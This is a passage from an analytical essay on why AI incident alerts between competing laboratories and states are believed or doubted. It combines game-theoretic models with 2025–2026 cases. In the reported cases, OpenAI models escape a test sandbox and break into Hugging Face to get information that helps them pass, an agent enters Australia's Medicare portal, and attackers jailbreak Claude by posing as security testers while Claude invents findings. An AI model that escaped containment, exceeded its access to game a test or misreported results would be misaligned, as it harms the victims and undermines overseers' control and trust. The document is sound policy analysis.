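The disagreement may come partly from what each study measured, since what people say about sheltering can differ from what they do. The results probably understate the damage that false alerts do between rivals. Sheltering takes a family perhaps half an hour, and nobody suspects the weather service of gaining from a false warning. A government that halts a training run over a false alert loses much more, and will ask who benefited. LeClerc and Joslyn's finding about probabilities seems to carry over. A reporter that puts the chance of an escape at 30%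 has not obviously lied if none occurred, and over many alerts the recipient can check whether its 30% claims come true about 30% of the time.

### The warning before Crocus City Hall

In March 2024 the United States sent Russia a true alert that Russia's president publicly dismissed as manipulation. On 6 March the CIA's Moscow station warned Russian officials of a plot by ISIS-K, an offshoot of the Islamic State, according to MCAC's *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials later said the warning had named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, as a potential target. The Russian state news agency TASS described the information as "general", Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported. On 7 March the American embassy publicly told US citizens to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours.

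Nothing happened in the 48 hours the public alert covered, and by 19 March it had looked like a false alarm for ten days. That day Vladimir Putin called the warnings "outright blackmail" and an attempt to destabilize Russian society. Three days later gunmen attacked the hall and killed 144 people. MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* notes that the warning had the venue right but was imprecise about the timing.

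Putin's speech may not reflect what his security services believed. Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure* reports that the day after the private warning, the services announced they had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. This suggests that they took the warning seriously at first, and they may even have thought they had dealt with the danger.

The United States gained little credibility in Moscow from its accurate warning before the Crocus City Hall attack. Russian officials accused Ukraine and the United States of involvement, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) comments that the Kremlin treated the warning as "proof" of an American role. Asiedu and Jacobson (2024), in *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered*, point instead to Washington's long-standing "duty to warn"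 policy of alerting other countries, including adversaries, to such threats. But a recipient that thinks the reporter might have caused the event will not trust it more for having predicted it. Recipients could easily respond the same way to an alert about an escaped model.

### Rare incidents and routine exchanges

Serious AI incidents are probably too rare for trust to be worth much in any one period. In the earlier example, a serious hazard arises in 2% of months. If belief in a true alert is worth 1 to the reporter, V is 0.02 a month. Even with δ at 0.99 a month, the limit is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, or about 0.6 if only 30% of lies are exposed. A lie worth two thirds of one believed alert would then leave the reporter better off. A lie that secured a decisive lead in AI would be worth far more, and a government with such a lead might no longer need its rival's trust.

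Preventing the harm an alert warns of also removes evidence that the alert was true. If every alert is genuine and the recipient prevents the harm in four cases out of five, it sees harm after only 20% of alerts, so they appear less accurate than tornado warnings. The recipient can partly avoid this problem by testing a reported flaw before fixing it, but it cannot test an intrusion that someone stopped abroad.

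*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies reporters whose recipients see every past message but never learn whether it was true. If a reporter sends alerts in 2% of months, recipients can't tell from the record whether it sends them when hazards arise or picks the months at random. A patient reporter can still earn trust if it prefers honesty to any other way of sending the same number of alerts. In many cases a small loss from lying is enough to ensure this, and formal penalties might impose that loss. But the model assumes that recipients know how often hazards arise. Nobody knows this for AI, so a reporter that sends too many alerts can claim that hazards are common.

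Because serious incidents are rare, the usual proposal is for the two sides to exchange routine alerts about minor matters as well. If they traded one small alert a month, worth a tenth as much to the reporter as a serious one, V would rise from 0.02 to 0.12 and the limit from 0.6 to about 3.6. Officials would also learn how often the other side makes honest mistakes and what it means by "severe". The higher limit holds only if the recipient would break off the small exchanges after catching a large lie. It might not, since a working software fix is worth having even from a known liar. A patient liar, like the enemy in Sobel's model, would also tell the truth in these exchanges.

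Raising the stakes gradually is one way to make the record more informative. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analysed a version of the problem in which the reporter doubts the recipient, as a laboratory might if it feared that a rival would use the details of a flaw to attack. They measure the recipient's possible bias b on a scale where the truth is either 0 or 1. When b is above 1/2, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and multiplies them by 4b² each time. With b = 1 and five exchanges, the first carries 0.3% of the total stakes and the last 75%. The reporter tells the truth as long as the recipient has always used the information as the reporter wished. A biased recipient therefore cooperates for a time, because if it misused one report it would lose the more valuable ones to come. With the last report, which carries most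 of the stakes, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

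## Two models of warnings between competing AI laboratories

Most models so far come from economics and diplomacy, where the sender is a seller, an adviser or a foreign minister. Two models from 2026 deal with AI laboratories directly. In one, an alert fails because the rival suspects the reporter has exaggerated it. In the other, the rival has proof of the hazard and sometimes speeds up anyway.

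### Why two laboratories may ignore an alert that both believe

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a race can delay action on AI risks partly because it makes alerts look manipulative. The paper models two competing laboratories, each with an early warning system whose findings the other can't see. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence.

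The paper finds a "hysteresis trap". Each laboratory fears losing its position in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling alerts fail to bring about joint action. Hysteresis means that a system's behaviour depends on its past as well as on present conditions. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21, the heating may be on or off at 20 degrees, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last.

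An example with invented figures shows one way such a trap could arise. Each laboratory would lose 100 in a disaster, which has probability p if neither does the safety project. If one laboratory does the project, that probability falls by a quarter, since the other could still cause the disaster. If both do it, the probability falls to zero. The project costs 5 for each laboratory that does it. A laboratory that does it alone also loses 10 by falling behind, and its rival gains 10.

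| Situation | Benefit of a project to the laboratory | Cost, including lost position | The project pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is not doing one | 25p | 15 | 60% |
| The rival is doing one | 75p | 15 | 20% |
| Both agree to start together | 100p | 5 | 5% |

When the risk is between 20% and 60%, the laboratories keep doing whatever they did before. If both are racing when an alert convinces them that the risk is 50%, neither will start a project alone. Each then has an expected loss of 50, which they could have reduced to 5 by starting together. If both had already started their projects, they would continue them at the same level of risk.

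A laboratory can escape this trap by going first if the rival sees its project and believes the alert. At a risk of 30%, a rival that believes the alert will follow, because 30% is above 20%. A rival that doesn't believe it will keep racing, leaving the first laboratory with an expected loss of 37.5 instead of the 30 it faced before. Going first is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 23% likely to believe the alert.

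*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, studies a similar gamble between firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 468*, every equilibrium ends in disaster when the firms have little trust that their rival is rational. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection of a rival's actions can make things worse at first, because each firm is more tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough.

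Actual harm might not persuade rivals to slow down either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. It predicts that a limited disaster, which some people expect to prompt cooperation, would have little effect by itself, and would speed up the race if each side thought itself the safer developer. It predicts a slowdown only if the disaster is bad enough to bring in outside liability or "windfall clauses", which are agreements to share the winner's profits. The invented figures fit this view, since the thresholds for acting would fall from 60% to 20% and from 20% to about 7% if neither laboratory could gain position from the other's project.

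### How selective evidence damages honest alerts

The early-warning paper's second result is that selective disclosure meant to make an alert look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. A rival that knows some reporters share only the one run in twenty that failed will also discount a complete and honest record, because it can't tell that record from a selective one.

Suppose a rival initially sees a 10% chance that a hazard is real, then receives a file of alarming test results. An honest laboratory would have such a file in 80% of cases where the hazard is real and 4% of cases where it is not. A laboratory that picks its evidence could assemble one whenever the hazard is real, and in 80% of cases where it is not.

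| Rival's suspicion that the reporter picked the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 19% |

If a real hazard meant certain disaster unless somebody acted, a trusting rival would pass the 60% threshold and start a safety project alone. Even a 10% suspicion would keep it below the threshold.

The paper concludes that alerts can be as credible as possible only if the rivals receiving them can nearly verify the evidence themselves. In the example, suppose the rival can expose four out of five files that a reporter has picked from harmless results. A file that passes this check raises the posterior to 64%, even with the 10% suspicion.

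This condition is hardest to meet for the alerts that matter most. A follower may have no model capable enough to reproduce what the leading laboratory has found. The leader could lend its model or explain its methods, but either would help the follower catch up. Two laboratories of nearly equal ability can check each other's findings much more easily, though each also has the most to lose by pausing alone.

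The paper also assesses how "strategy-proof" current early warning systems are, meaning how well they prevent anyone from gaining by misreporting. It then offers a simplified procedure for scoring alerts, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals developers did not intend.

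A safety case is a suitable basis for scoring alerts because it lists what must be true for the system to be safe. For example, a case might depend on the claims that a model cannot evade its monitors and knows little about its own situation. Two laboratories could agree in advance which tests bear on each claim and how many times to run each one. They could then score an alert by how many claims its evidence defeats and how much of the argument depends on those claims. The reporting laboratory would have less freedom to choose a frightening measure after seeing the results.

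The score would be only as good as the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside reviewers found substantive new concerns in Google DeepMind's case. An alert about a weakness that the safety case overlooked might receive a low score, even if the weakness was serious. The recipient therefore needs staff who can judge the safety case as well as apply the score.

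### When proof of a hazard is also news of progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that nobody can doubt the hazard and examines what else a rival learns from a true alert. Its motivating case is Anthropic's Mythos announcement. Laboratories with more advanced models find dangerous capabilities more often, so an alert suggests that its sender has made progress.

The reporter privately knows whether its tests have found proof of a hazard and whether its research is "advanced", meaning that it has reached a milestone but the rival could still catch up. It can publish an alert only if it has proof, though it may stay silent even then. The alert proves the hazard without revealing the reporter's progress. Outside defenders then take a protective measure, such as patching software, and the rival decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up (Ding calls speeding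 up "pursuit").

| Quantity in Ding's example | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the tests find proof of a hazard | 20% |
| Chance that the reporter is advanced | 70% with proof, 10% without |
| Rival's gain from pursuit | 10 if the reporter is advanced, otherwise 0 |
| Rival's cost of pursuit | 3, or 6 if there is a proven hazard |
| Reporter's loss from pursuit | 3 if it is advanced, otherwise 1 |
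| Reporter's cost of preparing an alert | Between 0 and 12, with all values equally likely |

Without any news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it keeps to its plan. An alert affects this calculation in two ways. Proof of the hazard makes pursuit more costly, but a higher chance that the reporter is advanced makes pursuit more valuable. If m is the probability that the reporter is advanced, pursuit pays after an alert when 10m is at least 6. The pursuit threshold is therefore 60%. In general:

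pursuit threshold = (cost of pursuit with a proven hazard − gain if the reporter is not advanced) ÷ (gain if it is advanced − gain if it is not)

If every laboratory with proof had to publish it, 70% of alerts would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always speed up. But alerts are voluntary, and advanced laboratories withhold more of them because they lose more from pursuit. A laboratory issues an alert only if its benefit from the protective measure, plus any outside reward, covers the cost of preparing the alert and the expected loss from pursuit.

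With a return of 4, the rival can't settle on either always or never speeding up. If it never sped up, a third of the laboratories with proof would report, whether advanced or not. Advanced laboratories would then send 70% of the alerts, enough to make speeding up worthwhile. If the rival always sped up, only 8% of advanced laboratories with proof would report, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced laboratories would then send 44% of the alerts, too small a share to make speeding up worthwhile.

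In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 60.61% of alerts. Among laboratories with proof, 18.18% of the advanced ones and 28.28% of the others send alerts. Exactly 60% of alerts then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival gains nothing by speeding up more or less often. Given the same evidence, a laboratory whose alert would cost 3 to prepare sends it if the laboratory is not advanced and withholds it if it is.

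A real laboratory is unlikely to set its research schedule at random, so Ding also considers rivals that differ in how easily they can speed up, for instance because some have spare computing power. Each rival then makes a definite choice, and the percentage is how often an alert reaches a rival that can speed up easily enough to make pursuit worthwhile.

The results depend on the rival still being able to catch up with the advanced laboratory. Otherwise, news of progress would discourage it. Alerts would also cause no pursuit if 60% or fewer of the laboratories with proof were advanced, because the added cost of the hazard would then outweigh the news of progress.

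### Why larger rewards can raise the risk

Ding treats the hazard as a possible accident that would hurt both laboratories. For a proven hazard, the protective measure lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. An alert therefore reduces risk on average if the chance of pursuit is below 75%. The changes in the table are averages over all projects, including the many in which nobody finds or reports a hazard.

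| Return from reporting | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Alerts followed by pursuit | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 11.25% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 4.95 | 22.5% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 33.33% | 50% | 100% | +0.0767 |

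Up to a return of 6.6, doubling the return doubles both the number of alerts and the chance of pursuit after each one, so the benefit from patching doubles but the harm from pursuit quadruples. A modest reward still helps because an unrewarded laboratory considers only its own losses and so reports too rarely. In this example, the best reward is 1.725, which brings the total return to 2.475. A laboratory that would lose 140 from an accident, instead of the 25 that Ding assumes, would need no reward.

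Without a reward, alerts always reduce the risk in this model, because a laboratory that gains only from preventing an accident will not send an alert if it expects pursuit to make the accident more likely overall. A large enough reward can make sending such an alert worthwhile. Publicity and legal protection count as rewards, so a laboratory may be rewarded even if nobody intended to reward it. Even without a reward, an alert may not reduce the risk if it protects the reporter's own customers while pursuit endangers people whose losses the reporter ignores.

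An official who tracked only published alerts would struggle to notice that a reward had become too large. The alerts would remain true, and the share from advanced laboratories would stay at 60% until pursuit became certain. Ding suggests comparing public alerts with confidential test records that laboratories must give to an oversight body. The comparison would also reveal which findings the laboratories had withheld.

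With little or no reward (a return of 1 or less), all laboratories may stay silent because each expects its rival to treat any alert as a sign of an advanced project and speed up. Ding thinks this outcome is fragile because a less advanced laboratory has more to gain by breaking the silence, and a rival that realised this would not speed up in response.

### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose laboratories can also send their proof to defenders without the rival learning of it. In the example, this reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident probability by 2 percentage points instead of 3. It also gives the reporter a return of 3.75 instead of 4.

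Advanced laboratories would lose 3 if the rival pursued them, so they are indifferent between giving up this 0.25 to report confidentially and issuing a public alert when the chance of pursuit is 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33%. If the chance were higher, they would all report confidentially. Public alerts would then come only from laboratories that aren't advanced, and the rival would stop speeding up. The chance of pursuit after a public alert therefore falls from 60.61% to 8.33%.

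More laboratories also report. Among those with proof, 31.25% of the advanced ones now send an alert, about a third of them confidentially, and 32.64% of the others send one publicly. Alerts now reduce accident risk by 0.1593 percentage points, up from 0.0244. Roughly four fifths of that reduction comes from public alerts, which now provoke much less pursuit, and the rest comes from confidential ones.

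| Arrangement, with the same figures | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voluntary public alerts only | −0.0244 |
| Voluntary confidential alerts only | −0.125 |
| Both, with a free choice | −0.1593 |
| Compulsory publication of every proven hazard | +0.2 |
| Compulsory confidential alerts | −0.4 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that requiring disclosure would not change which tests laboratories run. It might, because a laboratory that must disclose whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly.

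The confidential channel also has to offer nearly as large a reward as the public one. If its reward were more than 1.82 lower, no laboratory would use it, and pursuit would stay at 60.61%. The difference might be that large for a laboratory that gains investors or customers from a public alert. Ding therefore favours giving the same outside reward for both kinds of alert.

Hiding progress from rivals causes harm that a model of a single alert can't capture. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop a technology, with disaster becoming possible when the technology gets ahead of safety work. Each firm may hold back because racing now could lead the other to race later. If firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, one can build a large lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

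Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how the effect of secrecy depends on how decisive a race is, meaning how reliably the more capable side wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous arrangement only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private, because luck matters enough that a small advantage isn't worth a large risk.

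Ding's example favours secrecy more strongly. If the rival always knew whether the reporter was advanced, it would learn nothing about the reporter's progress from an alert, and a third of laboratories with proof would report. But the rival would speed up whenever the reporter was advanced, with or without an alert, and the accident probability would be 0.44 percentage points higher than with no alerts at all. That result leaves out the possibility, which Fudenberg and Koh emphasise, that a rival who sees restraint may return it. Laboratories could try to get both benefits by regularly disclosing their general capabilities and sending the details of particular hazards in confidence, though nobody has modelled the two together.

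### Disbelief and unwanted belief

The two models imply nearly opposite ways to treat the rival. In the early-warning model, the rival doubts the alert, so the reporter should help the rival come close to verifying the evidence. In Ding's model, the rival believes the alert and treats it as news of progress, so the reporter may do better not to alert the rival at all.

The better approach depends on who has to act. If a software company can remove the hazard with a patch, the reporter can tell that company in confidence without telling the competing laboratory. If the hazard lies in a training method that the competitor uses, the competitor has to hear about it and believe the warning, so the reporter must accept some risk of pursuit. The reporter could reduce that risk by sending a test that the competitor can run on its own models and leaving out results from the reporter's best model.

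Governments can't easily separate defenders from rivals. An American alert about power-grid software would go to Chinese officials who want to protect their grid and to know how far American laboratories have got. A confidential channel between Washington and Beijing would keep the alert from the public, but it would not give the protection that Ding's does, because the rival is the recipient. Neither paper models relations between states, where the stakes may be military and no outside body pays for honest alerts. Fudenberg and Koh say their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

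Ding's model also excludes fabricated evidence, since a laboratory without proof can only stay silent. If such a laboratory could instead send an equally convincing fake at the same cost, about 76% of alerts would be false at the rewards in the main example. The rival would no longer speed up, because most alerts would come from laboratories with neither a hazard nor an advanced project. Defenders would direct most of their effort at hazards that did not exist. The early-warning model allows reporters to slant their evidence, which makes it a better guide to alerts that a recipient cannot check.

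Neither model has been fitted to real data, so percentages such as 60.61% illustrate a mechanism and do not predict what any laboratory would do. Ding cites one case of a laboratory reacting to news of a competitor's progress. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but that news did not come from a safety alert. To show that an alert had caused pursuit, researchers would need to compare a rival's actions with its existing schedule and exclude purely defensive steps, such as giving more security teams access to a model.

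## How recent AI alarms were received and what confirmed them

Since late 2025, AI companies and governments have raised public alarms about intrusions, dangerous capabilities and theft. Enough information has come out to compare how people received each alarm with the evidence that later supported or weakened it.

### An espionage campaign without public traces

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the operation in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers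 bypassed Claude's safety training by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests, and Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

Outsiders could check almost none of this. The report named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the attacking computers' addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage.

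Security researchers were scathing about Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted one consultant's summary of it as "90% Flex 10% Value", and heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that another called it a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools already detected them. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had privately given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Some organisations could therefore check the alarm, but the critics could not see those organisations' findings.

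Klein also described the campaign as less autonomous than the headlines did. People did what he called the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and they reviewed Claude's output at several stages. He estimated that without Claude, the same work would have taken a team of about ten. The report says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The company would probably have left that out if it only wanted to advertise its model.

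The attribution to China is the hardest claim to assess. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups and that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because several other countries share China's time zone and an impostor could work the same hours. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

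A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. He would presumably have said this whether or not the accusation was true. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would more naturally have used a private model than an American one whose owner was likely to notice. She concluded that the attackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to send Washington a message. If she is right, the attackers wanted Anthropic to raise the alarm. Her observation would also fit an outsider who wanted China to be blamed.

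Some sceptics argued that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step attacks without human input. Events in 2026 showed that agents could do so by then. This makes Anthropic's account of what Claude did more plausible, but it does not strengthen its account of who was giving the orders.

### Mythos Preview and "fear-based marketing"

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders patch their systems first. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview.

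Altman had a point about the motive. Anthropic published benchmark results along with the warning, and a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how good it is. But the warning could be good marketing and still be true. Anthropic sent the details of unpatched flaws to the software's maintainers, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. This kept the evidence from the public for a while but gave it to the people best able to judge it.

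Maintainers have since patched some of the flaws. A patch is strong confirmation that the flaw it fixes is real, because maintainers normally reproduce a flaw before fixing it and would rather there were none. But it doesn't show that the unpublished flaws are equally serious, or that releasing the model would have been as dangerous as Anthropic implied.

OpenAI's later conduct lent support to the broader warning. Soon after the April announcement, it expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity capabilities, although the programme had been running since February and nobody has shown that the announcement caused the expansion. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted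 testers the model's strongest capabilities in that area. A company loses some sales by holding back capabilities, so this is better evidence than Altman's remark of what OpenAI believed. It isn't conclusive, because a company that thought its rival's restrictions were good marketing might copy them.

Mythos Preview also produced a result that anyone could test. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new way to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that the HAWK result was easy to check because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send out the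 code and let people watch it recover secret keys. The AES result only makes an attack faster. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack.

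### Two intrusions by OpenAI's models

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face the week before. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account. The models were taking a test inside a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet. They found a flaw in the sandbox, got out, and went to Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass.

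This is the closest real case to the escaped model in the earlier grid example, but its credibility was hardly in question. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity itself and had the attacker's commands in its own records. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing accident, and it admitted in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

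Hugging Face's records could show what the models did on its systems and what they looked for, but outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn what its staff had told the models to do and how the models got out of the sandbox. The public dispute was mostly about what the escape meant. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accepts that such break-ins happened but objects to treating them as signs of malice. He compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it.

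Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its own evidence. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government investigating an alert from a rival might face the same obstacle if companies in the rival's country owned the best tools. It would also have to consider whether those companies could see what it was investigating.

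In June an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister did not dispute that it had happened. He called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

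A victim can use traces of an intrusion only if it looks for them. Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was under way, but Australian officials went about three months without an alert and could not tell from its absence whether anything had happened. The delay alone doesn't show whether OpenAI knew and kept quiet or was slow to discover the intrusion. Either way, a late alert is harder to check because organisations often delete old logs.

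### Accusations of "malicious" distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of using it on an industrial scale to copy American models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The agencies said the practice had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said developers sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for whole teams to share.

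China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless the next day and said that the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. It also said that distillation is a common practice, including among American companies. The ministry was thus defending conduct it had seemed to deny, so much of the dispute may be over whether the copying was illegitimate. Outsiders cannot see what the Chinese companies did or the American companies' records of who queried their models.

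Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations. Their agreement adds little evidence, since both compete with cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has been gaining users in the United States. The three agencies may have relied on the companies' records, in which case the advisory is not an independent source either. The day the advisory came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Less than two weeks later he was discussing the new incident channel with Chinese officials, who had reason to wonder whether American alerts would be used to make the same argument.

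Repetition can also lead people to treat an accusation as fact. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* classes the April accusation as an incident in which harm has already occurred. The entry offers no evidence beyond the accusation, but anyone counting the monitor's incidents would treat it as established.

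### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that forces had begun planning a response. Biddle writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that it misidentified the cargo. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

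Like Hawaii's missile alert, this was a false alarm that officials passed on without anybody lying, though it was not an AI incident alert and nobody sent it to a rival. An AI laboratory that uses a model to analyse its own incident could in the same way pass on a detail the model invented, much as Claude gave its operators passwords that did not work.

The evidence for the near miss is thin. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes. Several outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN. Biddle's headline goes further than CNN's sources. Boarding the ship could have started a dangerous confrontation but would not necessarily have led to war, and the military called it off.

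### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

At the start of December 2026, two findings about cryptography became public within three days, and many people confused them. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers describing a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers read the papers and judged them interesting but no threat to anything in use.

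The other finding remains secret. On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

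Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was the first outside body to vouch for the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on Thursday that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers. But the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether British cryptographers had tested it. The NCSC did not change its own end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems.

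Everybody else had to guess from clues, which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST, which sets America's civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement that named no algorithms. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption used on the web were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that a widely used method called P-256 was "broken", though cryptographers may call a method broken merely because an attack on it is faster than it should be. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

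Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged in the official guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack P-256 and similar methods without a quantum computer. If he was right, the guidance revealed part of the secret to attackers, which is hard to avoid when telling defenders what to replace.

On Saturday 5 December the two companies confirmed that they were the source. In a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the post-quantum standards were unaffected and there was no immediate threat to the public,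 but the companies would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or break them completely.

### How much a competitor's agreement adds

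A warning from two companies that would gain from exposing each other's mistakes is stronger evidence than a warning from one. Suppose an outsider initially gives a claimed weakness a 10% chance of being real, and thinks either company would announce it in 90% of cases where it is real and 5% of cases where it is not. One announcement raises the probability to 67%. The effect of a second varies a great deal, depending on how readily the second company would endorse a false claim by the first.

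| Chance that the second company would endorse a false claim by the first | Probability after both have agreed |
|---|---|
| 5%, as if it knew nothing of the first | 97% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% |

In the last row, the second company would say the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so its agreement adds nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to endorse each other automatically. Altman mocked Anthropic's warning in April, when only Anthropic stood to gain from it. If the two laboratories did find the same weakness without knowing of each other's work, that would be close to independent reproduction.

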